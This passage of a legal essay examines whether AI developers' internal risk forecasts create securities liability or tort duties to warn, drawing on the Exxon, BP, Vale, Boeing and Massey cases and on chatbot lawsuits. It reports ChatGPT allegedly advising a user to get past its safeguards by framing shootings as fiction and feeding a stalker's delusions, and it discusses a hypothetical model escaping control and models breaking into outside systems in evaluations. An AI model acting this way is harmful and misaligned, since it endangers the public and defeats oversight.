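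The pause on releases may cost more, because Anthropic can't earn revenue from a model it doesn't sell. Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its growth. But Mowshowitz had taken the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and by the end of November it had done so. An investor could therefore argue that Anthropic had understated how much money it was willing to give up for safety, which is almost the opposite of arguing that it had hidden a danger.

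### What would an investor have to prove?

No investor appears to have sued over the prospectus. Under Section 11, buyers must sue within one year of when they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, a misstatement or omission, and within three years of the offering, so they could file claims until November 2029.

She would have to identify something materially false in the prospectus, or missing from it, as of November 18. The release pause is the most promising candidate. If Anthropic had already decided on the pause by then, its warning that safety measures might slow its progress would have presented a decision as a possibility. If it decided a week later, the prospectus was accurate on this point. Internal emails and board minutes would probably show when it decided. Axios reported on November 24 that employees doubted the strongest internal models could be safely released.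 This suggests that the debate began before the pause was announced, but it doesn't show that management had already decided.

A claim about the acceleration forecast would be harder to prove because Anthropic disclosed its determination and explained that it was based on expectations. The investor would need evidence that the undisclosed forecasts made that summary misleading, such as a forecast that Anthropic's research would advance faster than its safeguards within months.

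She would also need a loss that Section 11 recognizes. EconoTimes reports that the shares opened at about $111, 34% above the offering price. The statute measures damages from no more than the offering price of $83, so if she paid $111 and sold at $90, she would recover nothing. If she sold at $60, she could recover at most $23 a share. As employees and early investors sell unregistered shares, later buyers will also struggle to prove that their shares came from the offering, which the Supreme Court required in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023).

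Rule 10b-5 would let her recover losses above $83 if she could prove scienter. The rule also covers what Amodei has written since the listing. His statement that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" is the riskiest in the essay, because it is a claim of fact that internal records could disprove. He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." His stated belief is an opinion, but an investor could challenge it if his staff had told him AI could not be built safely and he had believed them.

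According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation."

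## What happened when other industries' internal risk estimates contradicted their public claims?

BP, Vale, Boeing and Massey Energy were each accused of knowing about a danger while telling the public something more reassuring, and the claims against all four ended in large settlements. ExxonMobil took two such cases to trial and won both.

### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

Exxon used two figures for the future cost of climate regulation. The first, the "proxy cost of carbon", represented the combined effect of the world's climate policies on demand for oil and gas. Exxon, which had published this figure for years, expected it to approach $60 per ton of carbon dioxide by 2030 and $80 by 2040 in richer countries. The second figure estimated what a particular project's emissions might cost. Its default values, which Exxon kept in a confidential planning guide, were generally lower than the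 proxy cost.

In March 2014, after shareholders asked how it was managing climate risk, Exxon published two reports describing the proxy cost. It also said its businesses had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when seeking project funding, but gave no values for these costs.

New York's attorney general sued Exxon in 2018. In its *NYAG Pre Trial Brief*, the state argued that Exxon had told employees to use costs far lower than the ones it had described publicly. In its *Exxon Pre Trial Brief* (2019), the company answered that one figure was for estimating global demand and the other for estimating a project's expenses. After a 12-day trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for Exxon. Anderson (2020), an Exxon lawyer who sent the decision to a federal appeals court, noted that New York had declined to appeal.

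New York lost its case against Exxon because Justice Ostrager found that the state had proved neither that Exxon misled the public nor that the alleged misstatements were material. The state didn't have to prove intent or reliance for its main claims, which it brought under the Martin Act, a New York securities law.

Ostrager found that Exxon had described the two costs as separate measures. Of the 27 internal models that New York's expert examined, 24 concerned Alberta, where the government taxed only part of a project's emissions. Exxon's planners had used the actual tax rules, and Ostrager saw no reason for them to use a less accurate default.

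On materiality, New York had said it would call investors who had been misled, but it called none. The only stock analyst it called, from Wells Fargo, read the 2014 reports about a year after they came out, and they did not change his view of the company. When New York's expert put the higher public costs into the 27 models, the projects still had an average annual return of 12.7%. Ostrager also held that no reasonable investor would rely on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away for projects that Exxon had not identified.

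Part of Ostrager's reasoning would protect almost any secret forecast. He wrote that Exxon's modeling choices could not have altered the total mix of information, because investors never saw the models. But any concealed fact is missing from the total mix. Under *TSC*, the test is whether disclosing it would have significantly changed the mix. There was also some evidence that Exxon's reports had confused people. The Wells Fargo analyst had written that Exxon applied its proxy cost to all future developments, which is roughly how New York said investors would read the reports. Ostrager's better argument was that the confusion made no difference to the analyst's valuation.

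A pension fund had filed a separate federal suit in 2016. The D&O Diary's *Rare Securities Suit Trial Results in Defense Verdict in ExxonMobil Case* (2026) reports that the judge largely refused to dismiss it in 2018. According to Law360's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al*, he also refused in 2022 to treat Exxon's win in New York as grounds for ending the suit.

The carbon cost claims then failed for a similar reason. In *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al* (2023), the federal trial court in Dallas refused to let investors pursue them as a class, because Exxon showed that the alleged misstatements did not affect its share price. Exxon's expert reviewed 480 analyst reports from around the time New York's investigation became public. Only six commented on the investigation, and none of those analysts changed a target price because of it.

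The court did let investors bring claims about Exxon's accounting as a class. One claim concerned a February 2016 warning to investors that, if prices stayed low, some of Exxon's reserves "could temporarily not qualify as proved reserves", the category for oil and gas that a company can extract profitably under existing conditions. The fund argued that this was already almost certain for one large Canadian project. That October, Exxon announced that it might have to reclassify about 3.6 billion barrels of oil sands reserves, and its shares fell.

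A jury sided with Exxon on May 14, 2026, finding that the investors had not proved any misrepresentation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026). Exxon's law firm, Paul, Weiss, valued the case at $3 billion in *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026) and credited witnesses who testified that Exxon's figures were sincere conclusions based on careful, documented work. The verdict suggests that good records of how a company reached its estimate can persuade a jury, but it doesn't settle how likely an event must be before saying it "could" happen becomes misleading.

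### Exxon's climate projections

The gap between what Exxon's scientists predicted about the climate and what the company said about it was wider. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) evaluated every available projection of global warming that the company's scientists documented between 1977 and 2003. Most were accurate, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government researchers. The study scored projections on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. After adjustment for actual carbon dioxide levels, Exxon's projections averaged 75%, while those that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 28% and 81%.

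Supran said in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) that Exxon had publicly exaggerated the uncertainties, criticized climate models and pretended not to know when human-caused warming would be measurable.

These projections did not decide either lawsuit. New York's case was about Exxon's statements from 2013 to 2016 about the cost of regulation, and Ostrager called it "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case." Someone who bought Exxon shares in 1985 would have struggled to show that they lost money because Exxon hid a forecast of warming that was decades away. Federal law also bars investors from suing under Rule 10b-5 more than five years after the violation, and it took far longer to find out how accurate Exxon's projections were.

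### BP's estimate of the oil spill

BP's internal estimates concerned an oil spill that was already under way. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Nine days later, BP told investors that oil was escaping at an estimated rate of "up to" 5,000 barrels a day. In a filing on May 4, BP attributed the figure to a government agency.

During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, BP said in its SEC filings that up to 5,000 barrels of oil were leaking a day. The SEC (2012) alleged that BP already had at least five calculations, estimates or sets of data pointing to a much higher rate, one as high as 146,000 barrels a day, and nothing to suggest that 5,000 was the maximum or the best estimate. BP's executives still defended the number and dismissed higher outside estimates as scaremongering. In August, a group of government and academic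 experts put the rate at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day. BP never corrected its filings, and it paid $525 million to settle the SEC's charges, which included violations of Rule 10b-5.

Khuzami (2012), then the SEC's head of enforcement, drew attention to the phrases "up to" and "current estimate". BP's highest internal figure was more than double the official rate, so BP could honestly have told investors that it did not know how much oil was escaping, but not that 5,000 barrels a day was an upper limit, because its own evidence suggested a higher rate. Quoting a government agency did not justify the claim, because BP had data that the government lacked.

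PBS's *BP to Pay Record $4.5 Billion for 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* reports that BP also pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts, including one for obstructing Congress by misleading it about the oil's flow rate.

Investors received a further $175 million in 2016, but Insurance Journal (2016) reports that only people who bought shares after the explosion could sue as a class. Earlier buyers had complained that BP exaggerated improvements in its safety procedures. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), a federal appeals court refused to let them seek compensation as a class for the fall in BP's share price after the disaster. The court reasoned that some of them would have bought the shares even if they had known the risk of an accident was higher.

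### Assurances about dams, aircraft and mines

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, told investors that auditors had certified all of its dams as stable. In January 2019, its mining-waste dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had been manipulating safety audits since 2016 and had obtained fraudulent stability certificates. The complaint, as quoted in NYU Law's record of the case, also alleged that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to get the certificates.

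Vale's claim was true in the narrow sense that the certificates existed, but investors would take a certificate to mean that an auditor had honestly checked the dam. The trade publication Compliance Chief 360 quotes the SEC's allegation that Vale had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards while claiming to follow the "strictest international practices." Vale had made many of these claims in sustainability reports, which are not financial filings. It settled for a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest (SEC, *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023).

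Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An internal review at Boeing then concluded that MCAS posed a safety issue, and the company began to redesign it. In November, Boeing issued a press release that highlighted possible errors by Lion Air's pilots and maintenance staff. The release called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" and did not mention the review's conclusion. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

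In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the SEC's charges, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC found that Muilenburg had edited and approved the press release, and that after the second crash he had told investors there were no gaps in the plane's certification despite knowing of documents that suggested otherwise. The SEC charged them under a part of the Securities Act that requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove that either meant to deceive anyone.

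Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that its injury rate was better than the industry average. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators found that Massey had kept two sets of books at the mine, recording hazards in an internal log but leaving them out of the official one. Investors sued, alleging that Massey had achieved its injury rate by not counting some injuries. In 2012 a judge refused to dismiss the suit, and Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, later settled it for $265 million.

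In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of lying to the SEC and to investors. The charges of lying rested on statements after the explosion that Massey did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules.

| Company | Internal information, as found or alleged | Public claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
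| ExxonMobil | Carbon costs for projects were generally below the published proxy cost | Projects included greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" | Won against New York in 2019; carbon claims failed to win class status in 2023; won investor trial on other claims in 2026 |
| BP | Oil flow might be as high as 146,000 barrels a day | "Up to" 5,000 barrels a day | $525 million to the SEC; $175 million to investors |
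| Vale | Dam fell short of international standards | All dams certified stable | $55.9 million to the SEC |
| Boeing | MCAS posed a safety issue | Plane as safe as any that had flown | $200 million to the SEC |
| Massey | Injuries missing from the reported rate | Injury rate better than the industry average | $265 million to investors |

### Why did Exxon win when the others paid?

A settlement doesn't prove that the claim would have won at trial. Companies settle to avoid bad publicity and the risk of a larger loss, and Exxon might have paid too if it had been less willing to fight. Five well-known cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample, though the contrasts between them are informative.

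The cases differ most clearly in how specific the public statements were. Investigators could compare "up to 5,000 barrels" or an injury rate with the company's own records. Exxon's phrase "where appropriate" left so much to its planners' judgment that New York could hardly show they had departed from it. Massey's history also supports this. Investors obtained a large settlement in a case that included a specific injury rate, while the jury acquitted Blankenship of charges based on statements about what the company condoned and strove for.

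How far ahead the companies were looking also mattered. Even the successful claims involved some forecasting, because a judgment that a dam is unstable or that software is unsafe concerns a failure that may never happen. But Vale and Boeing were judging a particular dam and a particular aircraft already in use, which engineers could inspect, while Exxon's figures depended on what dozens of governments might do by 2040.

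Senior executives' knowledge was less decisive, because it strengthens a claim only if there was a misleading statement. It made Muilenburg personally liable. Exxon's chief executive also knew about both carbon costs and testified about them at length, but his knowledge did not help New York because Ostrager saw nothing misleading in using two figures.

Investor losses matter mainly in private suits, since the SEC doesn't have to prove them. Vale lost more than $4 billion in market value after its dam collapsed. Exxon's investors also lost money, but they could not connect their losses to the carbon costs.

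All four cases in which companies paid followed disasters, which together killed 656 people, and this may explain more than any of these features. A disaster gives investigators a reason to collect internal documents, makes it hard for a company to argue that the danger was immaterial, and makes the company afraid of a jury trial. Exxon's products contribute to a much larger harm, but no single event made its internal figures look disastrous.

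### Would the same pattern hold for AI?

Known gaps in safeguards are the AI equivalent of the problems with Vale's dam. If a developer dropped an evaluator who was about to find its safeguards inadequate, then told customers and investors that another outside evaluator had approved them, a claimant would barely need to mention forecasts. The same is true of a failed test on a model that people already use. These are facts about an existing product, and the company's records would show when it learned them.

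Anthropic and BP both gave the public a number and kept more worrying estimates private. Anthropic's central private estimate narrowly supported its public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. BP's evidence, however, all pointed to a rate well above its public figure, and the official rate turned out to be more than ten times higher.

AI forecasts are much more useful to claimants than Exxon's because they usually concern the next few months or years. Ostrager's remark about costs 20 or 30 years away would do little to help a developer that privately expected to miss a safety deadline for its next model. Claimants could also see whether such a forecast came true before the five-year limit on Rule 10b-5 suits expired.

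Investors' reactions are harder to predict. Investors ignored Exxon's carbon reports, whereas the press widely covered Anthropic's risk warnings. Even so, Anthropic's shares opened well above the offering price. A developer's expert witness would cite that as evidence that news of danger doesn't lower a share price. A claimant would answer that investors may still react to a specific finding they had not seen, as they did when Exxon announced that it might have to reclassify its reserves.

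Developers benefit most from the lack of precedent. Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's projections against decades of temperature records. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way, since none has happened and a single event would reveal little about whether the right probability had been 2% or 20%. Exxon's scientists also largely agreed with outside researchers, while AI experts disagree so widely about capabilities and danger that a developer can find serious people to support almost any public position.

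That disagreement protects a developer only if the company's own evidence is also divided. BP could have found outsiders who believed the 5,000 figure, since a government agency had published it, but BP was hurt because its private estimates all contradicted it. A developer whose staff are divided between 1% and 20% is in a better position than one whose staff all say 20%, even if outsiders are equally divided in both cases.

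The defense that worked for Exxon may also work for AI developers. Exxon persuaded Ostrager that its two numbers measured different things, and a developer could say the same about a low risk estimate for current models and a high one for systems that might exist in ten years. The defense worked partly because Exxon had told the public that it used both measures. A developer that published only the low estimate, without explaining which models and period it covered, would have a weaker defense.

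Finally, some AI developers publicize the danger, whereas BP's executives attacked higher estimates. Amodei, for example, has publicly estimated a substantial chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. That makes it difficult to accuse Anthropic of hiding a general fear, but its reassurances about particular products could still be misleading. Boeing's statement about the 737 MAX would have been just as misleading if the company had warned for years that flying is dangerous.

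Even if a concealed AI risk led to a disaster, investors who bought the developer's shares beforehand might still face the problem that BP's earlier investors had in *Ludlow*. The developer would argue that many of them bought shares despite its open warnings of catastrophe, and would have bought them even if they had known the risk was somewhat higher.

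## Does tort law require a developer to warn people who might be harmed?

Securities law compensates investors, so it did nothing for the families of people killed when Vale's dam collapsed. People injured by a product or an accident sue under tort law. To win a claim that a company should have warned them, they generally have to prove that it knew or should have known of the danger, that it owed them a duty, that it gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. An internal risk forecast can be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger, but it rarely proves the other elements.

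### Warnings about products

Tort law is mostly state law, and judges create much of it. They often follow the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors, sets out the rules it thinks courts should apply.

Section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) covers anyone who supplies a "chattel", or movable object, for others to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it knew or had reason to know that the object was likely to be dangerous in its intended use, had no reason to think users would realize this, and did not take reasonable care to tell them. Bystanders can also sue if the supplier should have expected the object's use to endanger them. A supplier has "reason to know" of a danger when it already has facts that point to one, and an internal forecast is often such a fact. Whether a developer must also look for dangers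 is a separate question.

Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting those warnings made it "not reasonably safe." California courts ask whether the danger was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The warning also has to address the specific danger, so telling users that a chatbot can make mistakes does not warn them that some people become dependent on it.

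Section 10 extends the duty past the sale. A seller must issue a later warning if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them, and they can act on what it tells them.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

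Not every state has adopted this rule. The rule can be hard on the maker of a 20-year-old tractor that has changed hands five times. A developer that runs its own chatbot can comply much more easily, because it can put a notice on every user's screen the same day. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download may not know who is using them.

A developer can't defend its failure to warn people just by showing that its rivals don't warn them either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision that faulted a tugboat's owner for not fitting a working radio, although few owners did. The crew would have heard a storm warning over the radio.

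### Where the duty comes from

A company's duty to warn arises from creating or supplying a danger, or from a special relationship with someone involved. Predicting harm does not create the duty by itself, though a forecast is evidence of what the company knew and when. If Corvane, the hypothetical developer, forecasts that a rival's model will help criminals, it can generally keep the forecast to itself because it neither made nor supplied the model. But it may owe a warning to users of a dangerous chatbot it sells, even if it made no forecast, because it should have known of the danger.

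An internal forecast can be strong evidence in a failure-to-warn claim, since the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the developer knowingly or recklessly misled anyone. A forecast can also help the developer. If Corvane's staff carefully studied a danger and estimated its probability at one in a billion, a jury might conclude that leaving it out of the warnings was reasonable.

Speaking can create a duty in tort, much as it does in securities law. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. He then allegedly molested a student at his next school. The California Supreme Court let the student sue the officials. They could have declined to write anything, but once they recommended him, they owed a duty to anyone whom a misleading half-truth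 might foreseeably expose to physical harm. A developer that assures hospitals its model is safe, despite forecasting otherwise internally, might face a similar claim from a patient.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Sections 2(c) and 10 apply only to products, which the Restatement defines mainly as tangible goods. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim against the publisher, though it suggested that software might be different. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm for predicting whether defendants would reoffend before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

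*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major ruling on a chatbot. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, shortly after he turned 14, and later died by suicide. His mother sued. The company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

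That distinction probably helps people who sue over a missing warning, because a company can add a warning without changing what its characters say. It is harder to apply to a complaint about a chatbot's replies, since the app is designed to produce expression.

The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges. Law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories may offer plaintiffs "false hope", though he also considers the possibility that lawsuits will overrun the industry.

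No later court appears to have squarely decided whether a chatbot is a product. In April 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let a suit over a murder-suicide linked to ChatGPT continue, but he decided only that it didn't have to wait for a similar case in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In 2023, two California judges split on whether social media apps are products. One assessed the apps feature by feature and treated some features as products. The other rejected the product claims but let the users sue for negligence. Whether a chatbot counts as a product may matter less for warnings than it seems, because section 2(c) and negligence law use much the same test, which is whether the company behaved reasonably.

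The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

### Tarasoff and its limits

A developer may also learn that one of its users is dangerous. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) applies that exception to AI companies.

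Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians asked the campus police to detain him, but the police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person.

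The court did not impose the same duty on the campus police. They too had been told about Poddar and had spoken to him, but they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, and knowing about a threat did not create the duty by itself.

The danger must also be serious and, in many states, the victim must be identifiable. California wrote the duty into a statute in 1985, and therapists there can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognize no such duty. Washington is unusually strict. Its supreme court held in 2016 that the duty can extend to any foreseeable victim, even one the patient never named.

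It is unclear whether an AI developer is more like Poddar's therapist or the campus police. Many users confide in chatbots, and the developer can read the conversations and restrict or cut off the account. Lior sees a case for extending the duty. She points out that a therapist must break a strict obligation of confidentiality to warn someone, whereas technology companies have weaker confidentiality obligations.

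She also cautions that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, that a company's content reviewers are likely to be worse at it, and that developers have far more users than any therapist has patients. Suppose a company's staff flag 5,000 accounts a year for violent planning and five of those users go on to attack someone. If the company reported every account, it would give the police 1,000 names for each attacker, and 4,995 people might face questioning over fiction, anger or idle talk. Lior would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems have already flagged, which would still include all 5,000 accounts.

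### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI.

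A lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) says that eight months before the shooting, an automated check at OpenAI had singled out Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT as involving "gun violence activity and planning." Staff debated whether to tell the police and decided against it. OpenAI later said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. It banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting.

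Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the legal action had grown to 37 claims. British Columbia then filed its own suit, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Other plaintiffs say Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, was responsible for the decision. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved (Claims Journal, 2026). If staff did recommend calling the police, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI recognized the danger, but it would not prove that OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

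In a motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" does when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). On the usual reading of *Tarasoff*, this is a strong argument, because accounts of what OpenAI's staff saw in June 2025 describe scenarios involving gun violence but no named target, and no court is known to have held that a chatbot company has a therapist's relationship with its users.

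The plaintiffs have a better argument if ChatGPT made the attack more likely, because a company whose product adds to a danger doesn't need a special relationship to owe a duty of care. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. ChatGPT also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later told her how to make it work better. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both accounts could be true, because a few useful answers can add to the danger even if ChatGPT refused many other requests.

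Causation will also be difficult to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show that a call in June 2025 would have led the police to do something that still prevented the attack the following February. The campus police in *Tarasoff* were warned about Poddar and let him go, which shows how uncertain the effect of a warning can be. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar disliked ChatGPT's autumn 2025 updates, announced that she would switch to another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, but his apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

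No court appears to have ruled on the duty yet. OpenAI first asked to move the cases to British Columbia, arguing that courts there are best placed to judge questions of local policing, mental health care and gun regulation, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). If the cases move, *Tarasoff* will not bind the court that hears them. Canada's Supreme Court decided in 1999 that a psychiatrist could reveal an accused man's plans to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, but did not hold that he had to.

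On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations quoted in the court papers. OpenAI had filed its motion to dismiss weeks earlier, but the full text became public four days after her order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. That makes it harder to argue that the law prevented OpenAI from calling the police. Even where the act applies, it lets companies voluntarily share information in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

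In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That defense is harder to make about Van Rootselaar. OpenAI can't plausibly claim it knew nothing of her, because its staff had debated whether to report her.

### A danger to users

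Suppose Corvane's staff estimate that each year one in a million users of its chatbot will become dependent on it and seriously harm themselves. With 50 million users, that is 50 people a year. Corvane could warn all its users on screen, and the parents of younger ones by email. Users could then take breaks or stop using the chatbot, and both users and parents could watch for signs of trouble.

If a warning costs $1 million and would prevent one in five of the 50 injuries each year, a court would almost certainly find that Corvane should have given it. But each injured person must prove that a warning would more likely than not have protected them. If the only evidence is the one-in-five figure, all 50 claims fail, although a warning would have protected ten of the people injured.

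Many states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning unless the company shows otherwise. California courts generally do not, so users there need evidence that they would have followed one. Chat logs may provide this evidence, for example by showing that the user usually followed the chatbot's safety advice.

Litigants already dispute whether a warning would have changed what users did. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, alleges that warnings about psychological dependency would have made him more skeptical and prompted him to seek help from people, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In a suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to the filing quoted in Claims Journal's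 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI could argue from those messages that he would have ignored a warning too. His family could answer that the messages advised him to seek help but didn't warn him about the chatbot itself.

### A threat from one user

Suppose Corvane's reviewers conclude that a user has a 20% chance of attacking his former girlfriend, whom he has named. They could warn her and the police. She could then stay elsewhere, tell her employer or ask a court for a protective order. Most people would act on such a warning, so causation is easier to prove than in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The main obstacle is establishing a duty to warn, because a court would first have to extend *Tarasoff* beyond therapists or find that the chatbot had contributed to the danger.

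A woman suing OpenAI in California claims that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). He allegedly sent the reports to her family, colleagues and clients. Anyone reviewing his account could probably have worked out who was at risk.

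The user may also be the person in danger. Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing Google over his son's suicide and alleges that the company's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. California courts have been reluctant to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. It is also less obvious whom Google should have warned. Lior suggests that even adult users might need to name an emergency contact.

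### More cyberattacks by unknown people

Corvane now predicts that its next model will increase ransomware attacks on hospitals from 100 a year to 150. It doesn't know who the attackers will be or which hospitals they will choose, but it could still warn hospitals, the makers of their software and government cybersecurity agencies. Those warned could fix known flaws, make better backups and disconnect equipment that doesn't need to be online.

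A hospital that suffers an attack would struggle to win a lawsuit. Section 388 covers products used as the supplier intended, which excludes most crimes. The hospital would have to show that the attacker used Corvane's model and not a rival's, and that the hospital would have acted on a warning in time. If it can prove only the overall increase in attacks, there is just a one-in-three chance that its attack was one of the extra 50. If it lost only money, many courts would reject a negligence claim because tort law mainly compensates for injuries and damaged property.

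Corvane's forecast would help the hospital rebut a common defense, that a criminal's decision breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. That defense is weak when the company predicted the crime. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers should stay responsible for misuse, just as nuclear operators stay responsible for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate.

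Congress could settle the question either way. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing for AI companies to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes protecting developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse if they submit to approved private oversight. That protection would probably defeat the hospital's claim.

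### Losing control of an unreleased model

Finally, Corvane's safety team estimates a 5% chance that a model used only internally will escape the company's control within a year and cause mass casualties. The product rules probably don't apply, because Corvane has not sold or supplied the model to anyone. Ordinary negligence law does apply, because a company must take reasonable care when its own conduct puts others in physical danger.

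But reasonable care here means containing the model or switching it off. A factory owner can't leave a faulty boiler running just because he has told the neighbors it might explode. If the model caused a disaster, survivors would sue Corvane for running it, and a claim for failing to warn them would add little. They would also struggle to show what they would have done with a warning, since an ordinary person can't do much to prepare for an AI system that nobody controls.

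Suing before a disaster happens is even harder. Courts don't award damages for harm that hasn't occurred, and they usually want evidence that serious harm is likely and imminent before ordering a company to stop. An estimated 5% chance of disaster may not be enough. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that a lawsuit over the existential risks AI executives describe could succeed.

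A warning is much more useful after a small failure. When Anthropic's models broke into other parties' computer systems during evaluations, those systems had identifiable owners, who could change their passwords and look for damage if warned. A company that discovers it has put someone in continuing danger must generally take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, and a prompt warning is often the most obvious step.

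### Would a warning to everyone protect anyone?

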